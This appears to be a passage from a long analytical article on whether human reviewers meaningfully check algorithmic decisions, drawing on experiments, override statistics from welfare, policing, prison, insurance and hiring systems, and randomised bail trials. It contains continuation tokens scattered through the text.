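The three groups were almost equally good when the suggestion was right. Experience mattered a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, though even the most experienced radiologists were then wrong more often than not. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would miss this effect of experience. Because nobody read these scans without a suggestion, the comparison probably exaggerates the harm somewhat, as correct suggestions will have helped people reach the figures in the middle column.

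Experience also reduced reliance on the AI in the pathology experiment, but only modestly. Each step up in experience, such as from under five years to between five and ten, lowered reliance by 0.06 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it).

Training in how AI goes wrong differs from experience in the job. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside the usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

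Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

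GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the result doesn't depend much on how good the model was. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make them immune to flawed advice, but not whether they did better than untrained doctors would have. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

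A specific warning may do more than general training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students who classified images of tissue, concludes that such warnings make people less likely to absorb an AI system's bias. Skitka's students had also been warned, yet they followed most of the bad advice. However, the tasks were very different. Skitka's students also had to attend to a joystick, unlike those in the newer experiment.

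Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little knowledge of the task and nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and other studies of that kind that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. This is a good reason not to apply a percentage from a crowdworker experiment directly to loan officers. The results for experts are less reassuring about a clerk who has 300 files a day and no stake in any of them, because she resembles a crowdworker in those respects.

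### When people distrust the algorithm instead

There is also good evidence for the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people chose to rely on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the human. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

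The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. The pathologists showed some of this aversion too. They crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first view, whether or not the AI was right.

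The two tendencies are easier to reconcile if one separates what people think of a system from what they do with a particular output. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, measured both. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Dietvorst's participants had to decide whether to use a model at all, a choice that a reviewer in an office rarely has. The software is already there, and she needs a reason each time she departs from it.

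Feedback probably matters most, because people turn against an algorithm after they see it fail. A weather forecaster finds out the next day if a forecast was wrong. A loan clerk who signs a wrongful refusal will usually hear nothing more about it, because the applicant goes elsewhere, and if she wrongly approves a loan, a different department deals with the default two years later. She could work with a mediocre system for years without seeing the errors that would make her distrust it.

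Reviewers also tend to defer more when it is harder to form their own view. The pilot study contrasts its nurses with 223 dermatologists in an earlier experiment, who classified images in their own speciality. The dermatologists relied little on the AI, and relied more on its correct advice than on its wrong advice. Unlike a specialist looking at a skin lesion, someone looking at a probability of reoffending generally has no answer of their own before they read the machine's.

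The format of the output may also affect how much reviewers defer to it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters chose candidates from lists that an AI system recommended. On the study's measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, the recruiters' selections from them 0.791, and recruiters searching without them 0.813. The recruiters weren't just accepting what they were given, but they had to choose from a list. A reviewer who sees a single score with a recommendation to reject can let it through without making a choice. Hiring still lacks the kind of trial that medicine has, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls for experiments that compare recruiters alone with recruiters who see a prediction, with and without the evidence behind it.

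### Quotas, seconds and forms

A reviewer may also sign an output that she knows is wrong. The Robodebt staff who processed debt notices to meet their targets were not necessarily biased. A warning about automation bias, such as the AI Act envisages, might help a reviewer who has overlooked a mistake, but it doesn't help one who has noticed it and has no time to deal with it.

Quotas can leave reviewers too little time to check each output properly. If one output in 50 is wrong and a proper check takes 15 minutes, a reviewer who never misses anything finds one error every twelve and a half hours on average. A quota of 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day gives her 90 seconds for each. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people had no quota and spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. They still got about a third of the answers wrong, although everything they needed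 was on one screen, whereas a benefits file can run to dozens of pages.

More time alone would not solve this. Participants who spent longer caught somewhat more errors in the statistical models but also changed more correct figures. Extra time helps most when reviewers know what to look for.

Quotas also strengthen the psychological causes of deference. They create the time pressure under which the pathologists relied more on the AI, and they give reviewers a reason to read the score first and the file only if something seems odd. The employer usually decides how much time reviewers have, whether they see the score before the file, and whether they learn how their cases turned out.

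Many offices require a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the software. Overriding it therefore takes more effort and exposes her to more blame, because each override sends her manager a form with her name on it and an approval does not. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a refusal by the software is wrong. Her manager examines every override but only one in 20 approvals, and will criticise her for any mistake he finds. She has a 40% chance of criticism if she overrides the refusal and a 3% chance if she approves it. Under these rules, approving is safer for her unless she is more than about 95% sure that the software is wrong.

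This example assumes a reviewer who cares only about her own record, and most people care about more than that. But it doesn't require her to trust the software, be tired or misread anything. The Polish managers who discouraged overrides also feared scrutiny from above, so the same incentive can operate at several levels of an organisation.

Experimental evidence on this point is limited. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* had no manager and only had to type one number, but even that made them disagree with the AI less. Beck and colleagues leave open whether loan officers would react the same way if they had to document and justify each rejection of an AI recommendation. The effect could well be larger for loan officers, since their jobs may depend on their answers.

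## How often officials and insurers' reviewers overrule the machine

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors. An office usually has only a log of what its reviewers changed. It can calculate the override rate from that log, but not the share of errors its reviewers caught, because nobody has established which outputs were wrong.

### What an override rate can show

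Suppose a benefits office's software makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers override 100 decisions, 60 of them correctly. Their override rate is 1% and their error-detection rate is 12%. After review, 480 decisions are wrong, including 440 errors the reviewers missed and 40 correct decisions they changed to wrong ones. Without review, 500 would have been wrong.

This is office A in the table. The other two offices also handle 10,000 decisions.

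| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 80 | 500 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Overrides that were right | 60 | 76 | 450 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Error-detection rate | 12% | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 480 | 28 | 1,100 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but B's reviewers catch nearly every error, while A's miss most of them. Office C's reviewers look the most independent and catch 90% of the errors, but they overrule so many correct decisions that the office would make fewer mistakes without them.

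If W is the number of wrong outputs, O the number of overrides and C the number of overrides that were right, the number of wrong decisions after review is W + O − 2C. Review therefore reduces the total only if more than half of the overrides are right. (This counts a wrongly refused benefit and a wrongly granted one as equally bad, which the claimants might dispute.)

An override rate is more informative alongside the machine's error rate. Each override can correct at most one error, so the share of errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. In office A, where reviewers override 1% of decisions and the machine gets 5% wrong, they catch at most 20% of the errors. To find the error rate, the office would have to recheck decisions that its reviewers accepted. A random sample of 400 from the 9,900 accepted decisions would contain about 18 mistakes.

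### Employment profiles in Poland

Data from the Polish employment services' profiling scheme give something close to a national override rate. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites labour ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors had changed the software's result in 0.58% of all profilings, or about one in 170. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, so a counsellor who profiled each person once and changed profiles at the national rate would have made one or two changes.

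A wrong profile could deprive an unemployed person of support. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third had no access to the regular forms of support, and local offices rarely ran the special programmes meant for them. Nobody could appeal against a profile.

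The rate was low partly because counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. Interviews were also short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015 most took no more than four minutes, which left about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

These conditions make deference a likely explanation, but the 0.58% doesn't prove it, because nobody measured how many profiles were wrong. It is also unclear what would count as a wrong profile, because the software was supposed to measure "employment potential", which has no true value to check against. The ministry also refused to disclose the algorithm until a court ruled against it in 2016. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"),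 point out that restricted access to such algorithms makes it hard to judge whether their designers applied the statistics correctly or used reliable data.

The override rate also understates how much the counsellors influenced the results. The software took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and counsellors supplied the other 16. The ministry advised them to keep the list of permitted answers hidden, so they had to fit what people said to the options. The question about obstacles to work had 22 options, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who disagreed with the software could therefore change the result through the answers, without logging an override.

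Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, published a report on the scheme in October 2015, using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. The report recommended a right of appeal. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights around the world, Poland instead abandoned profiling in 2019 after a human rights challenge.

### Risk scores in Spain and Catalonia

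Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further abuse. An officer enters her answers to a series of questions, and the system assigns a risk level that largely determines her protection. This ranges from occasional, discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

Spanish police accept VioGén's risk score about 95% of the time, officials said in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit based on reverse engineering, gives the same figure and concludes that police leave the decision to an algorithm. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes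 the 95% to a 2014 study, so all three sources may well be reporting the same measurement, which is now 12 years old.

According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. A judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, and The New York Times found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk.

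Neither figure is an error rate. A low score gives a probability, so it can be accurate for a group of 100 women even if 14 of them come to harm. If most women receive low scores, many of the killings will be in that group even when the tool ranks women's risk well. To learn whether officers deferred too much, someone would have to count how many of the 55 files contain a warning sign that should have led an officer to raise the score. Without that count, the 95% could reflect a good tool, deference, or some of both.

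In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme after officials faced questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

Catalonia's prison tool, RisCanvi, has a similar agreement rate and better data on errors. Staff interview inmates at least every six months and enter their findings, and the software rates the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the level fits. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' level matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". His estimate comes with no period or number of cases.

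According to an official 2014 report, the tool had rated 77% of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk (its specificity). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. The three figures are consistent if about 11% of inmates reoffended. Of 1,000 inmates, the tool would then flag 85 of the 110 who reoffend and 383 of the 890 who don't.

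That makes 408 misclassified inmates per 1,000. Validators who agree with the software at least 95% of the time change at most 50 levels per 1,000, so even if every change was right, they corrected no more than 12% of the errors. The Catalan government now puts the tool's success rate at 75% to 80%, according to the newspaper Ara. If that means the share of inmates it classifies correctly, validators corrected at most 20% to 25% of the errors.

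So the validators leave most of the tool's mistakes in place, but this does not show that they are careless. The count of 408 relies on hindsight, and even a psychologist who studied every file might not be able to tell which of the flagged inmates would stay out of trouble. The prison service may have set the cut-offs low on purpose, preferring false alarms to missed warnings. The record shows that human validation cannot be making up for the algorithm's inaccuracy, but not whether anyone could make up for it.

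AlgorithmWatch reports that judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker, which makes the score very hard for inmates to challenge.

Euronews (2024) describes two outside audits of the tool since then. Eticas used data from 2015, while the Spanish firm Dribia had access to justice department data for 2015 to 2020. Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, but the algorithm had failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. The department told Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found a "robust predictive capacity". In these accounts, the audits examined the algorithm, not the validators.

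Staff elsewhere override comparable tools much more often. In Ontario, they changed the risk category in 15.4% of 40,539 cases, nearly always to raise it, according to *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021). *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* reports a rate of 32.5% among 597 young people in Québec. The Catalan and Spanish rates are therefore low for this kind of work, but a higher rate is not necessarily better, since the overrides in Québec did not make the tool's predictions any more accurate.

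### Denials in 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna is an unusual case because the time its reviewers spent is enough to show rubber-stamping, even without an override rate. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents about a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches.

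Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken her roughly 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

The 300,000 are all denials because the system automatically approved claims that matched the list, as one of the reporters explained on PBS. The documents don't show how many claims marked for denial a doctor approved instead, so nobody can calculate an override rate from them. But the doctors were rubber-stamping, however accurate the list was, because no doctor can open a patient's file and consider it in 1.2 seconds, and former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records at all.

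Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to explain further. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed PxDx, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed such claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

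Muney may be right about many of the claims, since an insurer's list can be medically sound. Appeals cannot show whether he is, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. That would leave 285,000 of 300,000 denials that nobody looked at again. Most of the bills were for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew that many people would pay them.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although a patient would generally need a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified. The internal appeal had failed to correct the mistake even though a doctor decided it and gave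 reasons.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding to its list a nerve test for which it was then paying every claim without review. Company officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, although the officials' presentation acknowledged that doing so would create "a negative customer experience".

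Later in 2023, two Cigna members sued in federal court in California. According to the trade publication HealthLeaders, PxDx had led Cigna to refuse payment for an ultrasound in one case and a vitamin D test in the other, and the suit alleges that the company bypassed the individual physician review that the law requires. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. To decide whether a doctor had to open the file, the court would not need to find out how many denials were wrong. The doctors who signed the PxDx denials would have met the licensing requirement in California's later clinician rule.

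### Low-scoring job applicants in the UK

Reviewers may also examine some outputs carefully and accept others with little scrutiny. In 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reported on employers' use of automated recruitment tools, which typically score each candidate's suitability. *Meaningful human involvement*, the part of the review on hiring managers, found that most employers believed they were only using the tools to support human decisions. They told the ICO that managers had to look at the scores and manually choose who advanced, but the evidence indicated that in practice the decisions were solely automated.

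The lack of human review mostly affected low-scoring applicants. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at these applicants' scores or answers. In its case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager submits them.

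A single override rate would hide this pattern. Suppose the tool rates 50 applicants green, 50 amber and 200 red. The manager interviews the green candidates and turns down 20 of them, then rejects all the red ones. She has overruled the tool in 20 of 300 cases, or 6.7%, a higher rate than Catalonia's. Her rate for the red group is zero, so if the tool misjudged ten of those applicants, she caught none of them. The employer will probably notice a poor candidate who scored green, because somebody interviews him, but it has no chance to notice a good candidate who scored red.

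The review suggests that managers deferred to the scores of low-scoring applicants and made no real assessment of their own. It describes a pattern but gives no rate, and it does not show how many of the rejected applicants were suitable. Some employers don't have even a nominal reviewer at this stage. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

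Recruiters also help design the scoring by setting the weights for qualities such as adaptability, and technical or psychological specialists may help configure the model. The regulator does not count this alone as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a candidate and cannot directly change a particular result. The regulator now expects employers either to give every candidate meaningful human involvement, including those with low scores, or to treat the decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards. The second option may be more honest for an employer with thousands of applicants and few recruiters.

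### The Home Office's immigration tool

The British government's use of recommendations in immigration enforcement is much harder to assess. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). In a November 2024 notice, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes the department's explanation that IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude cases according to set conditions, and then recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. The stated purpose is to let staff work on cases instead of searching for the next record.

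Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the regulator in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in the electronic monitoring of migrants. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that caseworkers receive unclear and inconsistent guidance, and that "design nudges" encourage them to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group argues that some decisions may therefore be solely automated. Computer Weekly reports that the submission is 94 pages long, and Privacy International says it draws on substantial freedom of information disclosures.

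IPIC remains in use. In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) lists the "opaque" tool among the systems that the Home Office uses or is testing, and describes officials routinely citing national security when they refuse to release information.

Privacy International's summary of its complaint gives no override rate, and even a very low one would be hard to interpret. Caseworkers might accept nearly every recommendation because the screen nudges them to, because the rules usually pick sensible cases, or because agreeing to look at a case next commits them to very little. If the last reason is right, the important questions are how they decide the case once they open it and whether anyone looks at the cases IPIC did not recommend.

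## When people do overrule, and whether decisions improve

As a group, American judges overrule risk scores far too often to be called rubber stamps. Researchers have studied them closely because court records show whether defendants released before trial turned up and stayed out of trouble.

These studies make it possible to separate two tests of a human-review mandate, independence and accuracy. A reviewer is independent if she can reach a different result from the software's and sometimes does. She is accurate if her decisions are at least as good as the software's would have been. A clerk who signs everything from an excellent system is accurate but not independent, while an official who overrules that system on a whim passes only the test of independence. The test under Article 22 of the GDPR is whether a person had real influence over the outcome, which covers independence but not accuracy.

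### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) soon after an arrest. It uses a person's age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, their risk of missing a court date and their risk of committing a new offence, and it flags an elevated risk of violence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the choice is between cash bail and a "signature bond", which is release on a signed promise to return.

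Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tested the tool there in what appears to be the first randomised field trial of a risk score in criminal courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the score only in even-numbered cases. The same judges therefore decided cases with and without the score, and the researchers knew what the tool would have recommended for every case.

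Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Judges who could see the tool's recommendation made the same choice in 75.5% of cases, so they overrode it in about 25%. Judges who could not see it made the same choice in 69.9% of cases. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and showing the recommendation raised it by only about six percentage points. The Spanish police and Catalan prison services have no such baseline, so nobody can tell how much of their 95% agreement is deference.

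The score may have mattered most when the judge was undecided. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases who had also missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The court official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which favoured release.

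Accuracy is harder to measure because only some mistakes are visible. We can see when someone a judge released commits an offence, but nobody can be sure whether someone given bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. Random assignment still makes it possible to compare error rates between two groups. Let b be the share of arrestees who get bail, m the share whom the judge releases and who then offend, and q the share who would offend if the judge released everyone. Bail then covers q − m of the people who would have offended, and the remaining b − (q − m) get it needlessly. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives an error rate of m + b − (q − m), or b + 2m − q. Nobody knows q, but it should be about the same in both random groups, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other.

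On this measure, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between judges with the score and judges without it. Judges imposed bail on 25.2% of arrestees without the score and 25.6% with it. But the Dane County judges did better than the tool would have done alone. It recommended bail in about 36% of cases, and following it every time would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it.

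The final results are similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new offences, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But new criminal activity did not change significantly (28% of all cases with the score, 27% without), and neither did missed court dates, time in jail or measures of racial fairness.

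This null result is weaker evidence about judges than it may seem. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the tool distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. If so, even a judge with perfect judgement could have prevented very little crime by setting bail differently.

The design also has a weakness, because each judge decided some cases with a printout and others without one. A judge who learned from the printouts which defendants the tool rates as risky could apply that lesson to the other cases, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to explore how such biases could shift the trial's estimates.

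### The same tool with harsher judges

A second trial of the PSA covered four counties in Utah, where judges made the first decision from a paper file, without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report on 9,855 cases in *Triage Score*. The table compares the judges' choices with the tool's recommendations in both trials.

| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
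|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

In both Dane County and Utah, showing judges the score raised their agreement with the tool by about six percentage points. When they disagreed with it, Dane County judges were usually more lenient than the tool, while Utah judges were nearly always harsher. Utah judges who saw a recommendation for release still set cash bail 72% of the time. They were clearly independent of the software, but that may not have helped the defendants it rated as safe.

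It is less clear whether the Utah judges were wrong to overrule the tool. In cases where the judge saw the tool's score and it recommended release, 14.8% of people on whom judges imposed bail had a new arrest within two years, compared with 11.8% of those released. The judges may have noticed some extra risk, but about 85% of the people on whom they imposed bail against the tool's recommendation had no new arrest in that time. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons can't show what would have happened under the opposite decision. Their fuller analysis generally favours showing judges the score if one regards cash bail as undesirable in itself, because the score made these judges more lenient.

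### Influence that fades, and recommendations as cover

Judges in other states have also departed from risk scores. In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, according to the summary of their study in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers had expected.

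It is debatable whether the Virginia judges' overrides made sentencing worse. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strictly following the tool would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences. Young people reoffend more, so a tool that predicts reoffending will score them as high-risk, yet many judges consider youth a reason for mercy. Overriding the tool for that reason is an error if the only aim is to predict crime, but a sentence also has to reflect how much the offender is to blame.

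A score's influence can fade quickly. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a large Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and release without a financial bond rose by 6.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (March 2026) reviewed this literature and concluded that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance among judges. They think the declining use of the Virginia tool should calm fears of automation bias in court. They also found that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing.

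Their conclusion is reasonable for American judges but probably doesn't extend to most other reviewers. Judges often hear from opposing lawyers, decide in public and have a professional tradition of independence. The clerk with 300 files a day has none of these. The task may matter too. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that research on automation bias has mostly looked at diagnosis and at monitoring machines, tasks with a right answer that a person could in principle know, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly looked at forecasts, where both people and algorithms inevitably make mistakes.

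A study of bail in Kentucky, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not cite, also complicates their conclusion. Kentucky judges already saw risk scores when the state began adding recommendations in June 2011. Judges received the recommendations only in cases with scores below a cut-off, so the economist Albright could compare similar cases with and without one (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023, *Algorithmic Help*). For cases near the cut-off, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

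Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. It gave them no new information about the defendant's risk, but a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime can point out that the official recommendation was to release. This is similar to the clerk who approves a refusal because only overrides need a written reason, but the effect on independence is more ambiguous. Some of these judges may have wanted to release the defendant all along, and the recommendation protected them from blame for doing so.

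Public pressure can push judges towards detention as well. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra compliance seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

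### Child-welfare screeners and the faulty scores

None of these studies shows whether people can tell a bad output from a good one. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to check. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or above, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

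For some time, database errors fed the tool zeros in place of certain facts about families, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared the workers' decisions with both the correct and the displayed scores. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

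The workers had a good chance of noticing the fault because they had information that did not depend on the score. They had heard the caller's account and could check the family's child-welfare and court records. Of the five conditions of real review, they had information, competence and some authority, though needing a supervisor's approval limited it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also had reliable instruments to check, but they were busy with a joystick.

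The result is encouraging, but most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, so large errors were uncommon. "Wrong" means only that the score differed from what the tool would have displayed without the fault. The study shows that workers could partly make up for a malfunction. It doesn't show whether they could improve on a tool that was working properly, or how many children were safer as a result.

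### Which judges' overrides help

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined the quality of judges' overrides in bail decisions made in an American city from October 2016 onwards. They used the court's random assignment of cases to judges. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

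Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study covered 62 judges, so the successful group contained only about six people. These judges were significantly less likely than the others to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of future misconduct. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the successful group chose information that helped.

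This is the clearest evidence that independence doesn't ensure accuracy. All 62 judges had the authority to overrule, and 90% of them made their decisions worse by using it. A law that guarantees judges the final say protects the independence of all 62, but it improves accuracy only for the other 10%.

The finding seems to conflict with the Dane County trial, where judges did better than the tool. The quality of the software probably explains part of the difference. The PSA is a simple points system that predicted misconduct poorly in Dane County, and more sophisticated algorithms can predict much better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and estimated that following it could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted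 risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They often treated dangerous defendants leniently because the current charge was minor.

These comparisons depend on what researchers count as success. In bail cases, the law narrows the aims, often to preventing missed court dates and new crimes, so a prediction is a fairly good standard for judging the decision. In sentencing, hiring or child welfare, someone who departs from a prediction may be pursuing another legitimate aim. Researchers who measure only the predicted outcome will record that departure as a mistake.

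### Combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 studies outside the courts that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the loss would be 2.3 points.

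The average includes opposite effects. Combining people with the AI improved performance when the people were better at the task, but adding a person made it worse when the AI was better.

An October 2026 update covers newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse experiments with generative AI, and now have 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI on its own.

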